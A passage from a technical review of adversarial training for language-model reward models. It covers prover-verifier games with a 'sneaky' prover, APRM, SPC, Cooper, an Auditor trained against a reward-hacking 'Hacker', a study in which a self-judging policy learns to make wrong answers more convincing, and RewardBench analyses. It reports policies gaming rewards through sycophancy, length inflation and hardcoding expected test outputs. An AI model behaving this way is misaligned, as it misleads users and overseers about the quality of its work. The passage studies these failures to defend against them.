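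| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Training on one attack also protected against similar ones. HotFlip training protected against typing errors nearly as well as training on typing errors did, but neither helped much against injected sentences. Injection training gave reward models some protection against the other attacks, but it made rerankers slightly easier to attack with all three kinds of edit. Training on PGD or paraphrases alone did little. The weak result for paraphrases suggests that the improvement Wu and colleagues found on fixed transformations may not extend to an adversary that searches for exploits.

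Combining the methods did not weaken protection against the individual attacks. The combined reward model resisted typing errors and HotFlip better than the models trained specifically against them, and it resisted injected sentences as well as the model trained for that attack.

The column for plausible word swaps is the most informative because none of the training methods used them. These swaps still succeeded 97% of the time against the combined model, although the search needed 83 steps on average instead of 49. Some of these successes may not be real errors, because the test assumes that an edited rejected answer is still worse than the chosen one. That assumption is safe for typing errors but less safe for dozens of sensible substitutions, which might correct a wrong figure or name.

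The high success rates partly reflect how long the search ran. Tamber and colleagues chose a large budget because reward models looked misleadingly robust under smaller ones. Reward models trained with Adv-RM may also look more robust than they are. The attack on them failed after two rounds, but it used a single type of adversary and about 12 hours of training per round.

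## Training the reward model and its opponent in alternation

Adv-RM attacks a reward model, retrains it on the exploits and attacks again, but only for two rounds. Reward-model self-play makes this repetition the main method. It trains the reward model and a generator that earns reward by fooling it, either alternately or at the same time.

### The case for an opponent that keeps learning

A fixed set of exploits becomes less useful during training, because pairs that the reward model has learned to rank correctly barely change it any further. A policy can still find other errors, as one did after Baldo and colleagues' retraining. A generator that trains against the current reward model gets no reward for exploits that have stopped working, so its answers should shift towards errors the model still makes. Each round would then supply harder examples than the last, without new human labels.

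The best-known precedent, cited by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *SPC*, is AlphaZero, which surpassed human champions at Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. The rules of Go determine who has won, but no such rules determine whether a highly scored answer is good, so training a reward model against an opponent requires some other source of labels.

Researchers have tried three arrangements. In the first, a generator corrupts correct work and the reward model learns to detect the damage. In the second, the policy is the opponent, and the reward model trains alongside it. In the third, a single model both writes answers and judges them.

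### Prover-verifier games

In an early version with language models, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a "prover" to write solutions to school maths problems and a smaller "verifier" to score them (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). The verifier is in effect a reward model, since it learns with the Bradley-Terry loss to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. A prompt assigns the prover either a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles it earns reward for solutions that the verifier scores highly, but they must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky one. A solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the known answer.

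In the game's ideal outcome, the helpful prover is always right and convincing, and no sneaky prover can fool the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues prove that this outcome is equivalent to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the verifier commits to a strategy first and the prover then plays its best response. The proof assumes that a prover can be any mapping from problems to solutions, and training real networks is not guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

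In each round, a verifier starts from the same initial weights and trains on solutions from the original prover and the provers of all earlier rounds. Half of these solutions are correct. The number of solutions per problem stays constant, so any improvement comes from the kind of solutions, not their number. A new prover then trains against the new verifier.

Finding an exploit generally took longer in later rounds. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, after the initial round none of three separate attacks succeeded within 8,000 training steps. With a thousandth, two of the three kept succeeding until round 4. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. This may be because a similar prover can more easily reproduce the verifier's mistakes, or because the settings were poorly chosen.

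The results also depended on how the provers were scored. When the scoring rule put correctness (or incorrectness, for the sneaky prover) ahead of persuading the verifier, the time needed to find an exploit did not rise consistently. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without checking the maths. If so, style had become a spurious feature created by the game itself.

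This work mainly aimed to make solutions easier for people to check, and it succeeded with some loss of accuracy. But later work on reward models uses the same basic design, with a deceptive generator and labels from known answers.

### Corrupting correct reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the finished answer. It can catch faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result, but labelling individual steps by hand is expensive. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) introduces APRM, a method that replaces the hand labelling with a game.

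The generator takes a correct step from a worked solution and rewrites it. The process reward model receives the question, the solution so far and the rewritten step, and classifies that step as correct or incorrect.

| Rewritten step | Judged correct | Judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Actually incorrect | Generator +1, reward model −1 | Generator 0, reward model +1 |
| Still correct | Generator −1, reward model +1 | Generator −1, reward model −1 |

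Because of the bottom row, the generator can't succeed by leaving the step unchanged. A program decides which row applies by comparing the rewrite with the original. It checks that the two are similar in length and wording, then looks for differences in the algebra or the numbers, illegal operations and inconsistent units. The method doesn't need steps labeled by hand, but it does need worked solutions known to be correct.

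A published example shows the errors becoming harder to spot. The problem involves a die whose faces change after the first roll, depending on whether that roll was odd or even. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later it correctly calculated the chance of then rolling a 2 as 2/6 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but it took the simple average and answered 1/4. The correct answer is 2/9, because the first roll is odd with probability 1/3 and even with probability 2/3.

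The reward model and the generator both start from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and take turns training, with five gradient updates per turn. Half of the reward model's training steps use original data, and the other half use rewrites from the current generator and earlier versions of it. The earlier versions are included to keep the reward model from repeating old errors.

#### The claimed equilibrium

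Juneja and colleagues prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. The proof requires continuous payoffs, players that can randomise, and a finite set of possible moves. The set is finite because steps have a maximum length.

A second theorem makes the stronger claim that training converges to a unique equilibrium, with the remaining distance shrinking by a constant factor at each step. Each player's objective includes a KL penalty and a bonus for randomness, which make it strongly concave in that player's own strategy. The theorem needs more than this. It needs strong monotonicity, which roughly means that the two players' gradients together always pull towards the equilibrium. The paper derives this from concavity, but it does not follow. Consider two players who choose numbers $x$ and $y$ to maximise

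$$U_1 = cxy - \tfrac{\tau}{2}x^2 \qquad\qquad U_2 = cxy - \tfrac{\tau}{2}y^2$$

Each player's objective is strongly concave in that player's own number, and $x = y = 0$ is an equilibrium. But if $c > \tau$ and both numbers start slightly above zero, each player's gradient is positive and both numbers keep growing. The regularisation has to outweigh the interaction between the players, and concavity alone doesn't ensure that.

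The concavity also applies to strategies, whereas training adjusts network weights. The paper concedes this in a footnote and says there that it does not claim to find the equilibrium. Even at an equilibrium, the reward model would only do as well as it could against this particular generator, and it might still be inaccurate on other errors.

#### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

The practical test measures how well another language model solves problems when APRM checks its steps, with up to five attempts at each step. The main comparison is with ReST-MCTS, a process reward model trained on data from a tree search. Averaged over four solvers, APRM did slightly worse than ReST-MCTS on MATH500, which comes from the same source as APRM's training problems. It did better on the unfamiliar benchmarks, by 5.2 points on OlympiadBench, 3.1 on JEEBench, about 2.5 on AIME25 and 1.6 on AMC. These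 figures are calculated from the individual scores, and the JEEBench gain differs from the 5.3 points stated in the paper.

The paper also reports that ReST-MCTS stopped helping with a larger solver, Gemma-3-27B, while APRM still helped. That conclusion depends on average scores of 72.6% for ReST-MCTS and 85.2% for APRM, a gap of 12.6 points. At least one of these averages must be wrong, because the gap on individual benchmarks never exceeds 6.4 points. The unweighted averages of the benchmark scores are 79.9% and 81.8%.

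The baseline labelled "Hard Neg." comes closest to testing whether the opponent needs to keep learning, because it was presumably trained on a fixed set of difficult errors. APRM beat it on every benchmark with both solvers tested, by an average of 3.3 points with one and 5.6 with the other. On college science problems, APRM's advantage over ReST-MCTS was only 1.2 to 1.7 points.

APRM also worked better than ReST-MCTS as a reward for training a policy. Gemma-3-12B reached 86.8% on MATH500 and 58.6% on JEEBench with APRM, compared with 83.0% and 51.6% with ReST-MCTS. Here the gain extended to the familiar problems.

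These gains depend on stabilising the training. Without the randomness bonus and an optimiser designed for games, average accuracy on three benchmarks with GPT-OSS-20B fell from about 85% to 78%, below the 81% that ReST-MCTS achieved with the same solver. APRM also still missed some kinds of error, notably theorems applied where their conditions do not hold. In one case, the solver used a test for alternating series on a series whose terms do not alternate. Juneja and colleagues suggest that the generator rarely produced such errors, perhaps because it was too small. A reward model trained this way can learn only from the mistakes its opponent can make, which may be why enlarging the generator helped more than enlarging the reward model.

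#### When the opponent is too weak

SPC (self-play critic), by Chen and colleagues, sets up a similar game but labels the steps differently. Another language model completes the solution many times from the original step and from the corrupted one. SPC keeps the pair only if completions from the original step reach the right answer at least 75% of the time and completions from the corrupted step never do. The critic writes a short analysis and then gives its verdict. It receives a reward of +1 for catching the error and −1 for missing it, and the generator receives the opposite reward.

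On ProcessBench, a benchmark of reasoning steps, the critic's average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 76.8% after one round. A second round between the improved critic and the improved generator lowered it to 72.0%. The generator had fooled the improved critic only 13.2% of the time, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the critic learned little from such a one-sided game. They instead matched the improved generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Retraining the original critic on the data from both rounds raised accuracy to 77.7%.

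All of the successful version's data came from games against the original critic, so it was not quite the escalating contest used to argue for self-play. The one attempt to train on a game against an improved critic made the result worse. Most of the benefit came from the first round.

The averages also hide some changes in the balance of errors. On DeltaBench, which contains longer chains of reasoning, the final critic recognised 68.2% of correct steps, up from 45.9%, but only 52.8% of wrong ones, down from 64.0%. Self-play made the critic more lenient on this benchmark, although it was meant to help the critic detect errors.

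### Updating the policy and the reward model together

A specialised generator may produce errors that no ordinary policy would make. Using the policy itself as the opponent avoids this, because the reward model then trains on the kinds of answers it has to score. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) sets this up as a contest over the gap between the policy's answers and "golden" answers supplied by annotators:

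$$\min_{r}\,\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{gold}}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

The policy $\pi$ trains to raise the scores of its own answers, and the reward model $r$ trains to score the golden answers above them. They alternate, one epoch at a time, with the usual KL penalty on the policy. In practice, the reward model trains on the original human preference pairs and on pairs in which the golden answer is chosen and the policy's answer is rejected. With Alpaca and LLaMA-2 as starting models, both the policy and the reward model improved over standard methods that used the same amount of preference data.

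These pairs always label the policy's answer as the worse one, which is reasonable at the start but less so as the policy improves. If some of its answers are as good as the golden ones, the reward model can fit the labels only by learning to recognise which answers came from the policy. The original preference pairs counteract this because their labels reflect quality.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the assumption by using maths problems with reference answers. Its reward model takes both the reference answer and the policy's solution as input. After each batch, a rule-based checker picks one of the policy's solutions that the checker marks as correct. A language model rewrites that solution to reach a wrong answer, and the reward model trains on the pair.

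The checker is reliable when it accepts a solution, but it misses many correct ones. In a test on 1,098 solutions, 345 of the 360 it accepted were correct. It also rejected 204 of the 549 correct solutions, often because it could not parse the format. The checker is therefore a good source of chosen answers but less reliable for confirming that rejected answers are wrong, since more than a quarter of the solutions it rejected in this test were correct.

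The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks after training with each kind of reward, calculated from the individual scores.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

The paper reports an average of 38.91% for Qwen with the fixed reward model, but the five scores average 29.2%, so the collapse was worse than reported. With the fixed model, the policy's training reward jumped to nearly 1 after about 120 steps as its accuracy fell, while the reward stayed around 0.5 with Cooper.

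Continued updates clearly prevented the collapse, but they may not have done so by correcting the policy's latest exploits, because the rejected answers are rewrites of correct solutions and not the policy's own high-scoring mistakes. A fixed reward model trained on the same pairs before the policy's training began would have been a useful comparison. Cooper's advantage over using the checker directly was also only half a point. The reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark stayed close to 89.7% throughout training, so that accuracy did not show whether a policy could exploit the reward model.

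### Auditing the score instead of retraining

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train a second network, the Auditor, to estimate the probability that a high score is deserved. Its opponent, the Hacker, is a policy rewarded for answers that score highly and that the Auditor rates as genuine.

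The Auditor's input is the reward model's internal representation of the answer, not the answer itself. This representation may contain signs of an exploit that the final score does not reflect. The Auditor's genuine examples are preferred answers from the original data that also pass a separate check suited to the task. Its examples of exploits are the Hacker's answers that score above the preferred answer but differ from the rejected one in an unusual way, judging by the reward model's representations. To keep the contest balanced, after a warm-up period the Auditor trains only while the Hacker is evading detection.

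The Auditor then stops training, and a new policy learns from the adjusted reward

$$R_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = R(x,y)\cdot A(x,y)^{\gamma}$$

where $A$ is the Auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine and $\gamma$ sets the severity. In one test the average estimate was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With $\gamma = 2$, a score of 0.9 would become 0.71 at the first value and 0.04 at the second. The formula makes sense only for positive scores, because it would move a suspect answer's negative score up towards zero.

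Adding pairs, by contrast, changes the reward model itself and relies on it to generalise from the examples to new answers. Beigi and colleagues compared the two approaches by retraining a reward model on the Hacker's answers. The table gives results for policies based on Llama-3.1-8B. Code gaming means passing tests without solving the problem, for example by hardcoding the expected outputs.

| Training | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming |
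|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor did best, but retraining on the same exploits achieved 79% of the Auditor's improvement on sycophancy, 85% on length and 64% on code gaming. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the Hacker's examples rather than from how they are used.

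Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the Auditor checking every answer throughout training, whereas a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. But a retrained reward model also scores every answer, and the Auditor is no longer being trained by that stage either. They argue that the Auditor can withstand an ordinary policy because it has already faced an opponent trained to evade it. This is plausible for exploits like the Hacker's but less so for new kinds. An Auditor trained on sycophancy could recognise length exploits fairly well, and vice versa, with an AUC (the chance of ranking a genuine answer above an exploit) of 0.75 to 0.77. Between code gaming and the other two problems, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

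### A judge without reference answers

All the methods so far use some outside labels, from known answers, worked solutions or annotators. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) studies training without them. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths questions and judged them itself, with no reference answers. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected, and repeated the process once. A hidden check, not used in training, compared the model's final answers with the correct ones.

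On the 1,319 test questions of the GSM8K benchmark, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.716 to 0.938. Accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The starting figure breaks down as

$$\underbrace{0.209 \times 0.964}_{\text{correct and accepted}} + \underbrace{0.791 \times 0.651}_{\text{wrong and accepted}} \approx 0.716$$

so the judge was already accepting 65% of wrong answers, and most of what it accepted was wrong. Training raised that 65% to about 91%. The policy had learned to make its errors more convincing.

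The inflation could have come from the training algorithm or from training on self-generated answers. Zhou tested this with an exact-match control, which used the same algorithm and data but preferred an answer only if its final number matched the correct one. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy moved by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by about 0.03. In the corresponding comparison with the judge's verdict as the reward, acceptance had risen by 0.14 while accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval. The small rise in accuracy also suggests that a reliable correctness check prevents this kind of hacking without necessarily teaching the policy much.

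The experiment suggests that APRM and Cooper work as much because of their outside labels as because of the contest itself. If a judge like this one had labelled the exploits, most of the convincing errors would have entered the training data as good answers. The experiment did not test either method directly, though, because nothing in it corrected the judge when it was fooled.

Zhou trained a policy against three judges from different model families, rewarding only answers that all three accepted. The share of wrong answers that passed still rose from 41% to 73%, and a larger judge that was not used in training also accepted more wrong answers. This result adds to the concern about errors that Adv-RM's two reward models share.

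The judge accepted 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to write down its own answer before comparing, down from 71.9% when instructions merely asked it to recompute the answer. In a version used for training, the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in the audits.

The judge's own answers can therefore replace a human answer key as the outside source of truth, but only if they are nearly as accurate. This judge solved 93% of the problems on its own. The policy was right only about 20% of the time, because Zhou had suppressed its reasoning to leave more room for error. In a coding test, answering first made a weaker judge slightly easier to exploit, since its own solutions were mostly wrong.

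The main result is also an extreme case because the policy's reasoning was suppressed. The gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed the policy's error rate, and it was only about 0.09 to 0.13 when the policy could reason normally and got most problems right. In a repeat with Gemma-3-12B, only three of five training runs showed the inflation. The remedy requires a final answer that a program can match exactly, which open-ended requests for advice or prose do not have.

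## What the added data does to scores in general benchmark categories

Training pairs that remove one fault may also change how a reward model judges answers without that fault. Researchers usually check whether this lowers scores elsewhere with RewardBench, since its Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning categories don't target any one exploit. Most report little or no overall loss. The published scores largely support this, but the test sets are too small to detect minor losses, and an average over categories can hide large losses in individual ones. Some of the reported gains are also less general than they look.

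### How large a change has to be

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, so a score would come out slightly differently on another sample. If a reward model ranks a share $p$ of $n$ items correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table applies this to typical accuracies. The margin is $1.96\sqrt{2}$ standard errors. Scores of two equally good models, each tested on its own set of items, would differ by more than this about 5% of the time. The last column shows how much a single item affects the overall score. All figures except the item counts and accuracies are in percentage points.

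| Category | Items | Typical accuracy | Standard error | Margin for a difference | Effect of one item on the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | 97% | 0.9 | 2.5 | 0.070 |
| Chat-Hard | 456 | 62% | 2.3 | 6.3 | 0.055 |
| Safety | 740 | 80% | 1.5 | 4.1 | 0.034 |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | 90% | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0.028 (maths), 0.013 (code) |

These margins are too wide for most comparisons, because both models are tested on the same items and mostly get the same ones right. A more sensitive test would count the items that only one model gets right, but the published tables give only the difference in scores.

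Adv-RM adds about 1,000 exploits found by an adversary to the training data, and the resulting changes in its benchmark scores may be due to chance. In Chat, Bukharin and colleagues report 97.21% for ordinary training and 96.09% for Adv-RM, or 348 and 344 correct answers out of 358. Even if only four verdicts changed, all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight. In Safety, Adv-RM got two fewer answers right. In Chat-Hard, it got 13 more right out of 456, a clear improvement only if fewer than about 44 verdicts changed in total. The 1.3-point gain in Reasoning is also within the margin of error.

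Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to choose which checkpoint of each reward model to keep, evaluating the models every 10 training steps. A checkpoint that had lost general ability would therefore probably have been discarded. The result shows that training with exploits can produce a reward model with normal RewardBench scores, but it is weaker evidence that the exploits do no harm.

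### The scores by category

The next table compares each augmented reward model with an ordinary one trained on the same original data. A scoring model rates one answer at a time, and a pairwise model compares two. An asterisk marks a change larger than the margin, which is recalculated from the accuracies in each row.

| Original data and reward model | Method | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
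|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700,000 mixed pairs; Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | RRM | 97.8 → 96.5 | 51.5 → 65.6* | 78.5 → 83.9* | 94.6 → 90.6* | +3.5 |
| HelpSteer2; Llama-3.1-8B, scoring | Adv-RM | 97.2 → 96.1 | 61.2 → 64.0 | 85.4 → 85.1 | 89.4 → 90.7 | +0.7 |
| UltraFeedback; Gemma-2-9B, pairwise | RRM | 97.9 → 97.1 | 63.6 → 71.1* | 77.5 → 74.7 | 85.9 → 87.3 | +1.3 |
| | Crome | 97.9 → 97.5 | 63.6 → 72.3* | 77.5 → 87.1* | 85.9 → 94.4* | +6.6 |
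| UltraFeedback; Gemma-2-9B, scoring | RRM | 97.3 → 97.2 | 58.9 → 69.2* | 69.3 → 73.1 | 91.2 → 94.4* | +4.3 |
| | Crome | 97.3 → 96.3 | 58.9 → 65.8* | 69.3 → 84.1* | 91.2 → 95.7* | +6.3 |
| UltraFeedback; Qwen2.5-7B, pairwise | RRM | 97.2 → 97.2 | 52.9 → 64.8* | 74.0 → 75.3 | 88.7 → 90.9 | +3.9 |
| | Crome | 97.2 → 96.4 | 52.9 → 61.7* | 74.0 → 82.2* | 88.7 → 92.3* | +5.0 |
| UltraFeedback; Qwen2.5-7B, scoring | RRM | 97.2 → 98.0 | 46.3 → 59.7* | 68.0 → 72.4 | 79.4 → 82.7* | +5.5 |
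| | Crome | 97.2 → 96.9 | 46.3 → 58.7* | 68.0 → 78.9* | 79.4 → 88.7* | +8.1 |
| UltraFeedback; Gemma-2-2B, pairwise | RRM | 92.9 → 94.1 | 33.3 → 43.8* | 42.0 → 47.6* | 46.7 → 79.4* | +12.5 |
| | Crome | 92.9 → 92.2 | 33.3 → 50.0* | 42.0 → 55.1* | 46.7 → 85.4* | +16.9 |
| UltraFeedback; Gemma-2-2B, scoring | RRM | 94.3 → 95.0 | 38.3 → 49.3* | 50.2 → 50.1 | 79.3 → 73.4* | +1.4 |
| | Crome | 94.3 → 92.7 | 38.3 → 53.6* | 50.2 → 60.0* | 79.3 → 83.5* | +6.9 |

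The first row comes from the original RRM paper by Liu and colleagues, and the UltraFeedback rows come from Srivastava and colleagues, who trained their own RRM models to compare with Crome.

Only two losses exceed the margin, both for RRM in Reasoning. RRM's score fell by 4.0 points in its own paper and by 5.9 points with the small Gemma scoring model. It rose in the other five settings, so the method does not consistently lower Reasoning scores.

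Crome's Chat score is lower than the ordinary model's in all six settings, by an average of 0.8 points, or about three of the 358 questions. These drops suggest a small loss in Chat but don't establish one. None exceeds the margin, and the six settings are not independent tests because they use the same questions and largely the same training data.

Crome had a higher average score than RRM in all six settings. It scored 6.5 to 12.4 points higher in Safety and 1.4 to 10.0 points higher in Reasoning. However, it scored lower in Chat in five settings, by up to 2.2 points, and lower in Chat-Hard in three, by up to 3.3 points.

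Differences between training runs are another source of error. Srivastava and colleagues trained each Gemma-2-9B model three times and report the mean. In Safety, the standard deviation between runs was 3.6 points for the ordinary scoring model and 0.2 for the pairwise Crome model. The results for the other two starting models come from single runs. In the first version of their paper, Crome's largest leads over RRM in Safety and Reasoning were 13.2 and 7.2 points. Those figures match one of the runs listed in the ICLR version, where the mean leads over three runs are 12.4 and 7.1 points.

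The pairwise RRM model's Safety score drops by 2.8 points, about three times the standard error implied by the variation between runs, so more runs would probably not remove the drop. But it amounts to about 21 of the 740 questions, and it would exceed the sampling error from the choice of questions only if fewer than about 110 verdicts had changed.

### Losses that an average hides

For RRM in its own paper, the change in the overall RewardBench score is

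$$\frac{-1.26 + 14.03 + 5.36 - 3.96}{4} = 3.54$$

The improvement in Chat-Hard alone adds 3.51 points to the average score. The changes in the other three categories almost cancel out, but Reasoning got much worse, with its error rate rising from 5.4% to 9.4%. A developer who wants a reward model for programming or maths could reasonably prefer the model trained without the added data, despite its lower average.

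A plain mean also gives each Chat question more than five times the weight of a coding question. If every question were weighted equally, coding would dominate the score, so the category scores are more informative than any single summary.

In their study of five named biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the average RewardBench score stayed essentially the same after they fine-tuned on 500 to 1,000 pairs against one bias. It fell by about 0.9% when they targeted length, jargon and vagueness together. The margin for an average of four categories is about 2 points, so neither result shows a loss. But they report only averages, and a 4-point loss in Safety would not show in the average if Chat-Hard improved by the same amount. They describe RewardBench as a coarse measure of how useful a reward model will be.

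Srivastava and colleagues also tested Crome on RewardBench 2, a harder successor in which a reward model usually has to pick the correct answer out of four. The overall score rose from 58.0% with ordinary training to 63.6%. Accuracy improved by 6.5 points on factual questions, 11.8 on safety and 15.4 on Focus, a category that tests whether answers stay on topic. But it fell from 63.9% to 61.8% in maths and from 33.8% to 31.9% on following precise instructions. The maths category has only 183 questions, so the drop is four answers and could easily be chance. Even so, the maths results show no sign of the 8.5-point gain in Reasoning that Crome produced on the original RewardBench. The correct and incorrect maths answers in that benchmark differ in format, and part of the gain may depend on this difference.

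### Gains that are less general than they look

RRM raised Chat-Hard by 7.4 to 14.0 points in every setting. Much of this gain is better seen as targeted than as an improvement in general judgement, because about half of Chat-Hard tests whether an answer belongs to its prompt, the same skill that RRM's swapped-answer pairs train. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 419 of the category's 456 items come from LLMBar, a collection of pairs that test whether an answer follows the instruction. In 134 of them, the rejected answer is a good answer to a similar but different prompt, and in another 92 it follows an altered version of the instruction.

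The same breakdown helps explain why Crome's standard tie pairs, which put two answers under an unrelated question, did best on RewardBench but not on reWordBench. In Chat-Hard, Crome scored 7.0 points below RRM without any ties, 7.6 below with paraphrase ties, 5.3 below with aligned ties, and 0.7 above with the standard ties. The 7.7-point gain from adding the standard ties raises the average by 1.9, which is their whole advantage over no ties. Safety scores were nearly the same in every version.

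Crome's gains in Safety may come mainly from filling a gap in the training data. Two Crome reward models each scored close to the model that wrote their counterfactual training pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 86.3% in Safety when it judged RewardBench directly, and the Crome model trained on its pairs scored 87.0%. The weaker Gemma-3-27B scored 86.1%, and the Crome model trained on its pairs scored 83.5%.

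A test with better original data supports this explanation. When Srivastava and colleagues trained reward models on 20,000 prompts from Skywork, the ordinary model already scored 88.7% in Safety, and Crome raised this by only 2.7 points, within the margin. Crome still raised Chat-Hard by 8.2 points and Reasoning by 6.7, and this time Chat rose too, from 93.6% to 96.0%. In some categories, the choice of original data mattered at least as much as the augmentation. Without augmentation, training on 20,000 examples from Skywork instead of 20,000 from UltraFeedback raised the Chat-Hard score by 13.7 points and Safety by 13.1, but lowered Chat by 2.5.

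Some large gains also start from a model that does worse than guessing. After ordinary training, the small pairwise Gemma model got only 33.3% of Chat-Hard right. Crome raised this to 50.0%, the score expected from guessing. The added pairs removed the model's tendency to prefer wrong answers, but they did not teach it to tell good answers from bad ones in this category.

### How much to add, and what to mix it with

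Bukharin and colleagues got the best results with about 1,000 adversarial pairs, and adding more made the results worse. They suspect that the exploits in these pairs are too similar to one another, so the reward model overfits to them. However, they measured the results by training policies in their artificial setting, so the experiment does not show how the extra pairs affected scores in RewardBench categories.

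Tamber and colleagues varied the weight of their penalty on edited answers rather than the number of examples. For the medium setting, they looked for the weight with the lowest loss on held-out data. They then chose weaker and stronger settings whose loss was higher than the medium setting's but lower than without the penalty. The strong setting's higher loss therefore results from how they picked the settings and is not a finding about strong training. The procedure still provides some evidence against an unavoidable trade-off, because it only works if adversarial training improves predictions on ordinary held-out data across a range of strengths.

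Crome's general accuracy seemed to depend more on the amount of data than its robustness did. When Srivastava and colleagues cut its training set by a fifth or a third, its reWordBench average held steady, but its RewardBench average fell from 87.9% to about 86%. Giving RRM 50% more training pairs raised its RewardBench average only from 82.5% to 82.6%, and no category moved by more than 0.9 points.

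Liu, Bo and colleagues compared two mixtures directly. Their benchmark, RewardHackBench, consists of the 419 LLMBar items and 784 new pairs about law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each good answer to introduce one fault, such as an invented court case or a missing part of a legal test. The flawed versions are on average only 1% longer, so length is of little help in identifying them.

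The team set aside 157 of the legal pairs for training. They took eight reward models that were already trained and fine-tuned them on these pairs mixed with either 471 or 785 ordinary Skywork pairs, which gave ratios of ordinary to legal pairs of about 3:1 and 5:1. They also tried changing the reward models without fine-tuning.

### HARVE: editing the reward head

Each of the eight reward models turns a prompt and an answer into a list of numbers $h$, its final hidden state. The last step computes the score $r = w^\top h$, where $w$ is a list of weights called the reward head, the only part of the model that HARVE changes.

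It starts by finding the three or four kinds of fault that a reward model handles worst on the training pairs. For each kind, it takes the pairs in which the model wrongly prefers the flawed answer and averages the difference between the two hidden states, $h_{\text{flawed}} - h_{\text{good}}$. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction $v$ that represents what the model wrongly rewards. An average of only nine pairs determines each direction, and some directions rest on three. HARVE then subtracts from $w$ its component in the space that these directions span:

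$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

Here $P$ is the projection onto that space and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. Moving a hidden state one unit along $v$ changes the original score by $w^\top v$ and the edited score by $(1-\alpha)\,w^\top v$. If such a move adds two points to the original score, it leaves the edited score unchanged at $\alpha = 1$ and lowers it by half a point at $\alpha = 1.25$.

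The team chose strengths between 1.10 and 2.50, so the edit reverses the preference in every model instead of just removing it. At 2.50, the new penalty is 1.5 times as large as the old reward. One-sided training pairs can cause a similar overcorrection.

The table shows average accuracy across the eight reward models, calculated from the individual results. The second column covers the faults that HARVE targeted in each model, and the third covers all other RewardHackBench items. The last column gives accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, in which the better answer has the plainer style.

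| Version | Targeted faults | Other faults | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3% | 79.9% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuned, 3:1 mixture | 68.0% | 80.7% | 56.6% |
| Fine-tuned, 5:1 mixture | 69.6% | 82.1% | 57.0% |
| Edited reward head | 86.2% | 80.9% | 61.7% |

For HARVE, these figures imply average gains of 24.0 points on targeted faults and 5.3 on RM-Bench, but the paper's text reports 21.1 and 2.4. The text also says that accuracy on the other faults rose in all eight models, but the individual results show it fell by 0.4 to 1.9 points in three of them.

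The edit clearly worked better on the faults it targeted. But the fine-tuning was light, using the same LoRA settings as Bharadwaj and colleagues with a quarter of their learning rate. Some reward models hardly changed, including one that stayed within 0.1 points of its original RM-Bench score. The small effect on general accuracy could mean that exploit pairs are harmless or that the models learned little from them.

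RM-Mistral-7B did change, and the effect depended on the mixture. With the 3:1 mixture, its score rose from 67.9% to 84.1% on targeted faults but fell from 71.5% to 64.8% on LLMBar pairs in which a polished answer hides an error. With the 5:1 mixture, it kept the targeted gain and reached 76.2% on those pairs. The additional ordinary data apparently prevented the drop, but the larger mixture also meant 50% more training steps, so the ratio may not be the only cause.

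HARVE also has losses on RM-Bench that its average doesn't show. GRM-Llama-3.2 rose from 53.0% to 56.6% overall because it improved greatly in chat and code, but its maths accuracy fell from 36.2% to 28.9%. With 529 maths prompts, that drop is larger than sampling error would explain.

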